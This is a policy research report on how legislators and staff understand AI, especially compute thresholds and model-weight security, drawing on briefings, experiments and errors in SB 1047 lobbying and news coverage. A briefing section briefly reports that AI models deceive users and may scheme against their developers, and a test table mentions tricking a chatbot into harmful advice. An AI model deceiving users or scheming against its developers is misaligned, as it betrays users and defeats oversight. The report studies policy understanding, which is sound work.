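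Staff's exposure to AI depends partly on which products administrators approve. In 2023, the Senate allowed three chatbots for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. It has since approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The House has approved those three and Claude. The House version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians, so an aide may get an unhelpful answer because of a setting rather than the model's limits.

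### Whether lawmakers need to use what they regulate

One House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that anyone overseeing AI should use it regularly. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, argued that lawmakers need to understand what the technology can do before deciding how to respond to it. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said more mildly that experience helps.

Senator Tim Kaine disagreed. He has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgement more than a chatbot's. Pallone later said in a statement, "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated."

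Pallone is right that a legislator can decide whether to regulate a product without trying it. Writing the rule takes more knowledge, but a legislator can get that from people who have measured what the product does, as drug regulators do. The critics' better argument is that AI changes so fast that a written account may be out of date by the time a committee reads it, while someone who uses a current model every week will notice when it starts doing work it couldn't do before.

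Casual use can also mislead legislators and staff, who may badly underestimate AI if they judge the whole field by the products they have tried. One British parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Kaine's main experience of AI was with a tool that summarised email chains, often incorrectly.

Using a chatbot is weak evidence that a legislator understands compute thresholds or weight security, because a chat window doesn't show how many operations went into training the model or who can access the computers that store its weights. A senator could use one regularly without learning the difference between FLOP and FLOP/s. Representative Don Beyer's return to school for a master's degree in machine learning is much better evidence, because a machine learning course has to explain training.

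### What briefers hear

People who brief legislators learn which facts surprise them. The most detailed account, from the UK, is García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. It covers 140 introductory briefings she gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%, with most of the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

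After meeting the first 70 or so parliamentarians, García Martínez judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot, for instance to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. These are impressions from conversations with people who had agreed to discuss AI risk. She first approached parliamentarians interested in the subject and later wrote to others without an introduction. Those who never replied may know less than the people she met, or they may have felt they already knew enough.

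Parliamentarians were often glad to ask what they called "silly questions". Many were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users, no engineer programmed it to. Some people assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Explaining how training works would not change that belief, because it is about companies.

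García Martínez also quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who was "shocked and humbled" by how many congressional offices didn't know basic facts. In December 2024, at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of the House didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works. In April, a district office director asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is.

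Of the three examples, the House member's mistake matters most for legislation. Someone who thinks engineers can read a model's weights like ordinary code may expect a regulator to find dangerous abilities by inspecting the weights. Whistleblower protection is a point of law that specialists in other fields of law might also miss. District offices mainly deal with constituents, so their staff are unlikely to draft an AI bill, though a director may well have to answer questions about a data centre planned nearby.

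Another advocate held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Many staffers seemed eager to learn and had no settled views. Many also asked whether the advocate had draft legislation. If an office takes a bill from an outside group, any compute threshold in it may reflect that group's understanding of compute, and the legislator who introduces it may never have considered the alternatives.

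Some gaps concern existing law rather than how models work. *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* draws on Booth's fellowship with the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Booth, a computer scientist, calls it a common misconception that nobody regulates AI in any meaningful way. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to explain why they refused a loan. Booth thinks this effectively rules out using deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, to support such decisions.

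Booth also points out that two of the seven federal financial regulators lack the power to examine and regulate technology companies that serve the institutions they oversee. One of the two is the agency that oversees mortgages. Members of Congress could give it that power without understanding technical terms such as FLOP.

### Which explanations worked

García Martínez had the most success when she cited other people. Listeners naturally ask why anyone should believe an advocate who says that AI could cause human extinction, so she showed parliamentarians a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, along with the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it. They read down the page, and some remarked on finding Bill Gates there. She also brought opinion polls, and newspaper articles that they often asked to keep.

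A famous person's signature gives a busy reader a reason to listen, but it doesn't explain anything. It would also help little with compute thresholds, because a staffer can find respected experts on either side.

Short lines worked because parliamentarians have to defend a position in their own words to constituents and colleagues. One that García Martínez recommends is "AI is grown, not built." This is a good five-word summary of training, and it could lead into an explanation of weights. But it leaves out the most important fact for security, that training produces a file someone can copy.

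She also compared AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, which their makers must show are safe before the public uses them. Listeners usually followed the comparison, although the conversation could move from AI to bridges.

Jargon was the most predictable failure. García Martínez warns against using terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", and against stating a conclusion before the steps that lead to it. A parliamentarian who doesn't know how developers train a model can't judge the claim that it might scheme against them.

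Explaining "10^26 FLOP" takes several steps, and the last is that the law uses this total only to pick out models for a closer look. If a briefer skips that step, listeners could easily assume the number marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

Explaining a problem without saying what to do about it also went badly. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

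Demonstrations can produce a stronger reaction than names or short lines. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes CivAI, a nonprofit that two software engineers founded after ChatGPT appeared. CivAI uses publicly available AI tools and information from sources such as LinkedIn to make phishing emails, compromising images and false news stories about particular people. California Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal let CivAI use his face and voice in a demonstration to legislative staff and called the result "a wake-up call". Michael Moore, who runs information security for Arizona's secretary of state, said, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." He showed the material to election officials from the state's 15 counties.

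CivAI doesn't recommend particular policies, so its founders have less reason than a campaign group to steer the audience towards one. But the enthusiastic reviews come from officials who took part in the demonstrations or passed them on. Legislators also learn only a narrow lesson from a deepfake. The tools that made it can fall far below 10^26 operations, so a legislator who leaves wanting to stop deepfakes might vote for a compute threshold that does nothing about them. CivAI's newer demonstration, on how AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, is closer to the dangers that concern supporters of these thresholds.

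### Support as a sign of understanding

García Martínez measures success partly by how many parliamentarians publicly support ControlAI's campaign. She treats a public stance as a "verifiable signal" that they understand the issue and care about it. She wrote in her first report that one in three of those she met had signed. By February 2026, the campaign had more than 100 supporters.

If one in three had kept signing, her 126 briefings of parliamentarians would have produced about 42 supporters. Either her briefings became far more persuasive, or many people signed for other reasons. She describes some of those reasons. Once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues, MPs felt safer joining people they trusted, and more constituents wrote in through ControlAI's email tool. This is ordinary politics, and some of the later supporters may understand AI very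 well. But we can't tell from a signature alone whether a supporter understands AI or just trusts a colleague or wants to reassure voters.

The statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" without defining which systems those are, so a member can agree with all of it and have no opinion on whether the law should identify them by training compute, cost or tests. Declining to sign doesn't show ignorance either, since a member may understand the argument and think it wrong.

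Insiders can also misjudge their colleagues. Before the campaign began, the staffers and MPs who saw the draft all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about other second-hand impressions, including that of the Republican senator who told Otterbein et al. that the number of colleagues who use AI is "not very high".

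### Asking about compute and weights

These sources barely mention compute or model weights. Jacobson and colleagues asked about facial recognition, hiring software and self-driving cars, which were the main topics in state AI policy at the time. Mass_Driver's examples of the data centre and the unreadable model come close. The most relevant detail may be García Martínez's warning about "frontier systems". Several laws use "frontier model" as a legal term and define it by training compute, so legislators may be voting on the definition of a term that already confuses them.

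Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys find out which parts of the subject officials feel least informed about, including the technical side. It would be better still to ask factual questions. Five would cover much of what a legislator needs:

- How many times larger is 10^26 than 10^25? (Ten.)
- Is a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP a total or a speed? (A total.)
- Does crossing the threshold mean that a model is dangerous? (No.)
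- Can a model below the threshold be dangerous? (Yes.)
- If someone steals a copy of the weights, can the developer switch it off? (No.)

A drafter who gets all five right but still sets the threshold just above the largest model built by a company in the district probably has reasons other than misunderstanding.

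## Experiments: how officials respond to technical information

Surveys can show what officials know, but testing whether a better explanation would change what they do requires randomly assigning officials to receive different information and comparing the results.

### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report an experiment of this kind on AI policy. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all of them, to invite them to a webinar for state legislators that December.

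The email had six versions. Some offices received a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received factual information with fact sheets. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these three types came in two frames, one about ethical and social implications and one about economic and technological competition.

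Schiff and Schiff counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%, a difference too small for them to call either one better. The ethical and competition frames also did equally well.

The abstract reports only these relative increases. A 34% increase could mean a rise from about 3% of offices to 4%, or from about 30% to 40%, so the abstract shows which emails did better but not how many offices engaged with them.

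In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as "at least as persuasive as expert information" and add that stories seem to help legislators "get up to speed quickly". The experiment supports neither claim, because it didn't measure what anyone learned or whether anyone changed their mind. An aide who clicked a link and closed the page ten seconds later counted as engaged. Recipients were also clicking on different material. An office that read about Williams learned that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, which is useful but doesn't explain how the software works.

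In the experiment, narratives got legislators' attention as well as expertise did. That is somewhat encouraging for briefers who rely on stories and demonstrations, since legislators have to read an email to learn from it. But the experiment gives no reason to drop the explanation once a legislator is paying attention.

Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more, which is more encouraging for anyone trying to inform lawmakers who are new to the subject.

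### Trials in other fields

None of the following trials concerned AI, but they show what researchers usually measure when they send evidence to officials.

For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and its effects on mental health. When the email contained figures for the legislator's own state and an estimate of what maltreatment cost that state, 22.8% of recipients opened it. The rate was 14.8% for state figures without costs and 18.5% for national figures without costs. Purtle and colleagues call the gap between 22.8% and 14.8% a 42.6% difference, apparently dividing by the average of the two rates. Dividing by the lower rate gives 54%, which is another reason to ask for the rates themselves.

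The cost estimates did not lead more people to click through to the one-page policy brief containing the evidence. The difference in opening rates is uncertain because the researchers assigned whole states to each version of the email, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in their multilevel models.

Legislators' stated preferences were a poor predictor of which emails they opened. In a 2017 survey, state legislators, especially Republicans, had rated economic evidence and local data as extremely important. In the experiment, the email with both raised opening rates among Democrats but not among Republicans.

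Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a similar study of attention to emails about substance use.

Meetings with researchers can do more than emails to get lawmakers to use research. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 trial with 96 congressional offices. Trained staff asked some of the offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who could help. The other offices received publicly available research materials. Over the next six months, 23% more of the offices in the first group introduced a bill that referred to research. Their staff also rated research 7% more useful for understanding issues, but no more useful as a direct basis for policy.

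The count of bills shows that the meetings changed what offices wrote, which none of the email studies can show. But a bill qualified if it cited a study, quoted a statistic or called for new research. An AI bill ordering a study of compute thresholds would qualify even if its sponsor mistook FLOP, a count of operations, for a measure of speed.

Adam Zelizer studied how briefings affect the positions legislators take. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefing about 75 legislators on real bills. Each legislator heard about four bills, picked at random from 16, so Zelizer could compare the same person's positions on bills with and without a briefing. Zelizer concluded that a lack of information limits the positions legislators take, and that staff can supply that information. But a legislator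 who changes position after a briefing may have understood the bill or simply trusted the briefer.

### How officials weigh numbers

Other experiments test how officials interpret evidence they already have. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government employees how much they would pay for hypothetical programmes. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, the 192 participants came from 22 agencies. When a programme's impact doubled, the amount they would pay rose by only 33%. The general public was even less sensitive to impact.

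Toma and Bell found that two simple aids made officials' valuations much more sensitive to impact. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into an annual cost per person affected. Officials may reasonably think that helping the second thousand people is less urgent than helping the first, but if that were the only reason for their low sensitivity, a clearer presentation should have made little difference.

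A figure of 10^26 operations probably causes the same difficulty when it appears alone. A briefing gives a legislator something to compare if it also includes 10^25 and shows how long a given number of chips would take to reach each figure.

Officials also have trouble with uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants predicted how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw results, including one that was two percentage points above or below their prediction, and then predicted again. Some results had narrow confidence intervals, which indicate a precise estimate, and others had wide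 ones.

Participants changed their predictions more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. They ended up too certain, with 95% confidence ranges 31% narrower than their initial beliefs and the evidence justified. Policymakers began with more confidence than researchers despite knowing less about the programmes, but Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how biased the two groups were.

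If legislators treat evidence about AI the same way, they will remember that more compute usually means a more capable model and forget how rough the relationship is. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to sample sizes than to equivalent confidence intervals. Instead of describing a margin of error, a briefer could therefore cite Hooker's point that researchers often base scaling laws on fewer than 100 models.

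### Numbers as large as 10^26

The research on very large numbers mostly tests students and members of the public, and uses amounts far below 10^26, so applying it to legislators and compute thresholds is an inference.

In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) report four studies on government spending. Participants struggled to tell how much larger a programme costing billions was than one costing millions. They did better at ranking programmes and judging ratios when the researchers rescaled the amounts to thousands or less. Gretchen Chapman, one of the researchers, recommends in a Carnegie Mellon University article that numbers be put in a range people can appreciate.

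Nautilus' *How to understand extreme numbers* describes experiments by David Landy and colleagues in which people marked large numbers on a line. About half placed them well. About 35% treated thousand, million and billion as evenly spaced, so they put a million roughly halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. The samples were small, but the mistake is easy to recognise because "thousand, million, billion" sounds like counting one, two, three.

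People can easily make the same mistake with exponents. They may read 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 as evenly spaced, when the second gap is ten times the first. Writing the numbers out in words wouldn't help much, since few people have any sense of how large a septillion is.

Rescaling the numbers might make thresholds easier to compare. If a briefing calls the European threshold of 10^25 operations one unit, the Californian threshold is ten units and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is three. A legislator can then see that only the European rule covers that model, without having to imagine septillions of operations. The units don't show whether ten is a lot, so the briefing still needs to say how many chips the training takes and what it costs.

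Practice with feedback may help people understand large numbers more than visualisations do. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students made errors about twice as large when placing numbers in the billions as in the millions. Answering questions and getting feedback reduced their errors at the larger scale, but an activity based on a linear visualisation did not. A briefer with ten minutes might do better to ask a staffer which of three models a threshold covers, and correct the answer, than to show another chart.

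### A fixed threshold in a fast-growing field

Legislators who understand the size of a threshold still have to judge how long it will remain useful, and people are bad at this kind of forecast. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants looked at graphs of an epidemic and predicted its course. They greatly underestimated the growth, even though they were living through COVID-19. Predictions were better with logarithmic graphs, on which each step up the axis multiplies the number by the same amount.

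*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people in earlier experiments greatly underestimated growth when they extended a series, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. More data points did not make the extrapolations more accurate.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, and a legislature sets its threshold at ten times the compute of the largest existing model, a developer will reach it in about 20 months. A person who underestimated that growth by using only a fifth of the exponent would expect compute to grow by a factor of 4^0.2, or about 1.32, each year, and reaching the threshold to take more than eight years.

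Nobody has shown that legislators make an error of this size, and a drafter can use a calculator or ask someone who knows the growth rate. But *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their own forecasts, so a drafter may see no need to check. A calculator also fixes only the arithmetic, so it doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the kind of growth involved.

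The same bias would affect judgements about efficiency. Someone who underestimates how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute will also expect the threshold to last longer than it will.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people misjudged exponential growth considerably less when it was presented as a decreasing series. A briefing could show legislators the falling price of reaching the compute threshold. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, Clark's $104 million for 10^26 operations would fall to $52 million after about two years and $26 million after about four. A legislator who chose the threshold to spare small firms can see from those three numbers that it will spare fewer of them over time.

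### Testing comprehension directly

None of these experiments tested whether officials understand compute thresholds or model weight security. *AI-Voyager* (2026) comes closer. Its participants explored AI legislation with a chatbot's help, then answered questions such as "What is this proposed law about?" and "What are two important rules or provisions?" These questions suit a bill as a whole, but a participant could answer them well by saying that the bill regulates large models and requires safety reports, while still mistaking the 10^26 threshold for a measure of speed.

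A better test would recruit state legislators, legislative staff and the agency officials who would apply the law. Each would read a one-page bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a duty to protect model weights. Researchers would then give each person one of four short texts at random: a plain explanation of the threshold (perhaps the hundred-word version given earlier), a story about a model that crossed it, a plain explanation of weight security, or a story about stolen weights.

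Everyone would answer the same questions on both subjects. People who read about weights would show how well officials understand the threshold without help, and the reverse. Along with the five factual questions suggested above, the test should ask participants to apply what they know:

| Question | Answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can help someone make a biological weapon. Does the threshold cover it? | No | Treating the threshold as a test of danger |
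| A developer doubles the speed of its chips and trains the same model in half the time. What happens to the training compute? | It stays the same | Confusing a total with a speed |
| The largest model used a tenth of the threshold, and compute grows fourfold a year. When will a model reach the threshold? | In less than two years | Underestimating growth |
| A hospital pays to use a model through an API. Who holds the weights? | The developer | Confusing use of a model with possession |
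| A user tricks a chatbot into giving harmful advice, and an employee copies the model's files to a private drive. Which is a failure to protect the weights? | The copying | Confusing misuse with theft |

Participants should also say how confident they are in each answer, because a drafter who is wrong and certain is less likely to ask for help than one who is unsure. A second test a few weeks later would show how much they still remember by the time the bill comes up for a vote.

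About 370 people would be enough to detect a large effect, such as 50% correct answers in one of the four groups and 70% in another. Recruiting them would be the hardest part. Jacobson and colleagues got answers from about 2% of state legislators by email, but the 2017 survey cited by Purtle and colleagues reached 475 of them and tested what they knew about childhood trauma. Vivalt and Coville surveyed 31% of eligible people at their workshops and only 10% of those they contacted by email afterwards. They also had an interviewer sit with each participant, which in this experiment would stop people from asking a chatbot for the answers.

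Later versions could change one feature of the explanation at a time, such as whether it shows 10^25 next to 10^26. *What policymakers want* (2026) uses this method to study which features of evidence, such as sample size and cost, make officials more likely to recommend a programme.

The most useful part of the test would be asking participants, before and after the explanation, to say what they want the bill to achieve and to edit its text. If a legislator wants to cover every dangerous model, learns that some are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and then adds a capability evaluation to the bill, the original text was based on a misunderstanding.

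## The public record: technical claims in testimony, lobbying and news

Much of what lawmakers hear about AI comes from companies with a stake in the law, campaigners, and reporters working to a deadline. Any of them can get a technical fact wrong by accident, as when a reporter adds "per second" to a total number of operations. They can also simplify, leaving out a detail the listener turns out to need, or stretch the facts to win an argument. Telling these apart usually requires guessing what the speaker knew. Most of the mistakes on record are ones an opponent had a reason to point out, so they illustrate how claims go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

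### The "black box" claim

In late 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told the US president, the US Senate and the UK Parliament that the "black box" problem, a central one in AI research, had been solved. Developers can see every weight in a model, but they generally can't explain why those numbers lead to a particular answer. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, the a16z partner Casado (2023) wrote, "Recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem."

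*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, reports that the president and Parliament received almost the same sentence. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so it is not a neutral source on a16z. But it quotes the sentence in full, and Casado's own statement matches it closely.

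Casado was arguing against limits on open-source AI. When programmers publish ordinary software, thousands of people can read the code and find its flaws. A published AI model consists mostly of weights, and nobody can tell by reading billions of numbers whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can still test and experiment on an open-weight model, which is an advantage. But the comparison with reading code works only if researchers can explain what the weights do, so Casado's argument depended on the black box problem being solved.

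It wasn't. A year later, one of the field's more impressive demonstrations explained why a small model ranked 9.11 above 9.9. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce recorded which kinds of text activated each part of the model. When the model compared the two numbers, parts associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses became active. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing those parts corrected the answer. This was progress, but researchers needed months to correct a mistake that a programmer could fix in minutes in ordinary code.

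*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, describes problems the field had not yet solved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also still writing about the consequences of models' opacity that year.

Researchers objected quickly and strongly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said of the claim, "It's not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation." The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to President Biden, admitted he hadn't proofread it and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also conceded the point when pressed. If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

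The claim probably had little direct effect on policy. The letter to Biden appeared four days after he signed Executive Order 14110, too late to shape it. The senators at the forum could also ask other people, and the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, among those who submitted statements. But a legislator who already believed that engineers can read a model like a program, as one House member did in 2025, would have found nothing in Casado's statement to contradict that.

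The false sentence helped a16z's case. The firm invests in AI companies and sent the sentence to three sets of officials, so it is hard to call this an innocent slip. The error could still have started with a writer who misread news about interpretability research, and Carmack's admission suggests that nobody checked very carefully.

### What SB 1047 would have done

In 2024, a16z became a leading opponent of California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models, those that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, to test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The firm launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill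 in September, Casado told Fortune (2024), "I’m a venture capitalist, so clearly I’ve got a bias, right?"

The most alarming claim, made in a letter organised by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, was that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Developers would have had to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. A developer who honestly but wrongly predicted that a model was safe would not have committed perjury.

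In its reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) made a better argument against the bill than the Y Combinator letter did. It said company officers would have to swear to estimates of how likely and how severe various harms were, on which careful people can disagree. Officers would worry that a prosecutor might later call an omission deliberate, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less useful. This is a reasonable objection to the bill's use of perjury, but it doesn't make the claim about jail true.

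Opponents also said that developers would have to prove their models safe. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's trade association, warned that developers would have to certify a model as "entirely free of potential hazards". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the word "guarantee". The bill at that stage required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. a16z fairly replied that the bill didn't explain what the phrase did mean.

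The opponents had a stronger argument about changes that other people make to a model. The industry group SIIA (2024) quoted a passage from the May text under which a model could have a "hazardous capability" even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had modified it. Developers would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with the weights. Wiener's supporters would say that the passage was meant to do this, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reports that removing them could take 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. But the May text also let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability, which Brookings considers a real flaw.

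Both sides overstated their case about start-ups. Wiener wrote that the bill didn't cover them at all. The bill had no exemption for start-ups, only the thresholds, so a young company that spent $100 million training one large model would have been covered. a16z called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But that threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and run its products.

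The firm also misapplied a compute threshold. It quoted a clause covering any model made by *fine-tuning* a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, then said that GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B exceeded this threshold. The clause covered none of them, because their developers had trained all three from scratch. None was a fine-tuned version of a model above 10^26 operations, since no publicly released model had yet reached that level. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations in total, but Epoch AI, the research group whose data the firm cited, puts GPT-4 at only about 2.1 × 10^25. From the same figures, the firm predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

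This mistake would be very hard for a legislative aide to catch, because the quotation is accurate and two of the three models had used that much compute. The aide would have to notice that the clause counts only the operations used for fine-tuning.

The dispute over open-weight models was about the wording of the bill's shutdown requirement. Developers had to be able to shut down a covered model, which nobody can do once other people have downloaded the weights. Wiener said this "only applies to models within the control of the developer". a16z replied that the text attached that condition to modified versions and copies but not to "a covered model" itself. The firm had read the text correctly, and Brookings agrees that the wording could have caused confusion. The legislature then added the condition for covered models too.

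Wiener and a16z also disagreed about whether a company could avoid the law by leaving California. Wiener said the law would apply to any developer that did business in the state. a16z answered that the text contained no such provision, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Neither made a technical error, and only a court could have settled the question.

In August, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee sent Wiener a letter criticizing the bill (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)), and nine House Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, then opposed it publicly. Gandhi disputed several of their factual claims in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi left open whether the errors were intentional. These members represented California, and several were close to its technology industry, so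 the same doubt applies to them as to the lobbyists.

The legislature amended the bill to address some of the inaccurate claims even though Wiener had corrected them. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and the penalty of perjury with a civil penalty. Brookings thinks the false claim about certainty probably contributed to the first change, but there was also a sound legal reason for it, because courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care. The amendment Brookings regards as most significant stopped the attorney general from suing a developer before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. The AI company Anthropic had asked for that change, which didn't depend on anyone misunderstanding the bill.

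Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. His objection was similar to Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds. The message did not include the claims about jail or guarantees.

The corrections had no visible effect on a16z. In September 2025, a year after the veto, its head of government affairs still listed "banning open source" among the bill's provisions (McCune, *The Precautionary Empire*, 2025). The bill never contained such a ban. One can argue that it would have made releasing weights too risky for some companies, but the firm had had a year to make that narrower claim instead.

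### Lost exponents and added seconds

The lobbying against SB 1047 also confused FLOP with FLOP/s. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an a16z interviewer asks partner Anjney Midha about a threshold of 10^26 operations "per second". Midha correctly describes the threshold as a total. The interviewer then says that a 1990s Macintosh G4 had enough computing power for the bill to treat it as a national security threat, and Midha calls this "a great historical example".

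A G4 performed roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26 operations. The example comes from US export controls in the 1990s, which limited the sale of computers based on their speed, not the total number of operations they performed. a16z made the same comparison in its letter to Wiener, noting that the old limits would cover today's smartphones. At the letter's figure of 15.8 trillion operations a second, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26. Cheaper computing will bring more developers over a fixed threshold, but no phone or desktop computer will cross it by getting faster.

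The Associated Press made the same mistake in September 2024, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. The version of its article on ABC News, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, described the threshold as "100 septillion, calculations each second". Other outlets republished the article, including The Star in Malaysia (*How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, 2024), KSL in Utah (*When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*) and SecurityWeek (*How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*). SecurityWeek also repeated "per second" in its subheading.

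Someone at the AP seems to have noticed the error. An excerpt on the website of Tulane University's Murphy Institute (*How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*) has the same opening without "per second", and describes the number as calculations "to train AI systems on huge troves of data". The four republished copies kept the error. A news agency can't make every outlet that carried the first version replace it.

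The article contains another likely error. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, compares training to pressing the buttons on a calculator "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times". The European and Californian thresholds are ten trillion *trillion* and a hundred trillion *trillion*. Either Aguirre or the reporter apparently left out the second "trillion", making the numbers a trillion times too small. Few readers would notice, because both versions are too large to imagine.

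Most of the article is sound, including its statements that the European threshold is a tenth of the American one, that no public model had reached 10^26, and that officials regarded the number as temporary. The quotations are more likely to mislead readers than the wrong unit. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of a16z, asked, "What if that’s the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" SB 1047 would have required the developer to test a model that large, but his question implies that the law would forbid it. Aguirre described training compute as the best available measure "by general consensus", but a few paragraphs later the article quoted Hooker calling the thresholds shortsighted.

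Writers often print 10^26 with a raised 26, and copying the text into an email or a database can strip the formatting and leave 1026. This has happened in text copies of a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, the 2025 law that succeeded SB 1047, and of Enterprise AI World's *California Becomes First State to Pass Landmark AI Regulation into Law*. Websites that link to Clark's post on the cost of training have likewise turned the European threshold, 10^25, into "1025". An A100 chip performs 1,026 operations in about three trillionths of a second, so a threshold that low would cover almost any computer program.

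The writers probably knew the right number, but an aide who receives the plain text may not, and a spelling checker or hurried editor won't flag "1026" as wrong. Both "10^26" and "100 septillion (1 followed by 26 zeros)" stay correct when copied as plain text.

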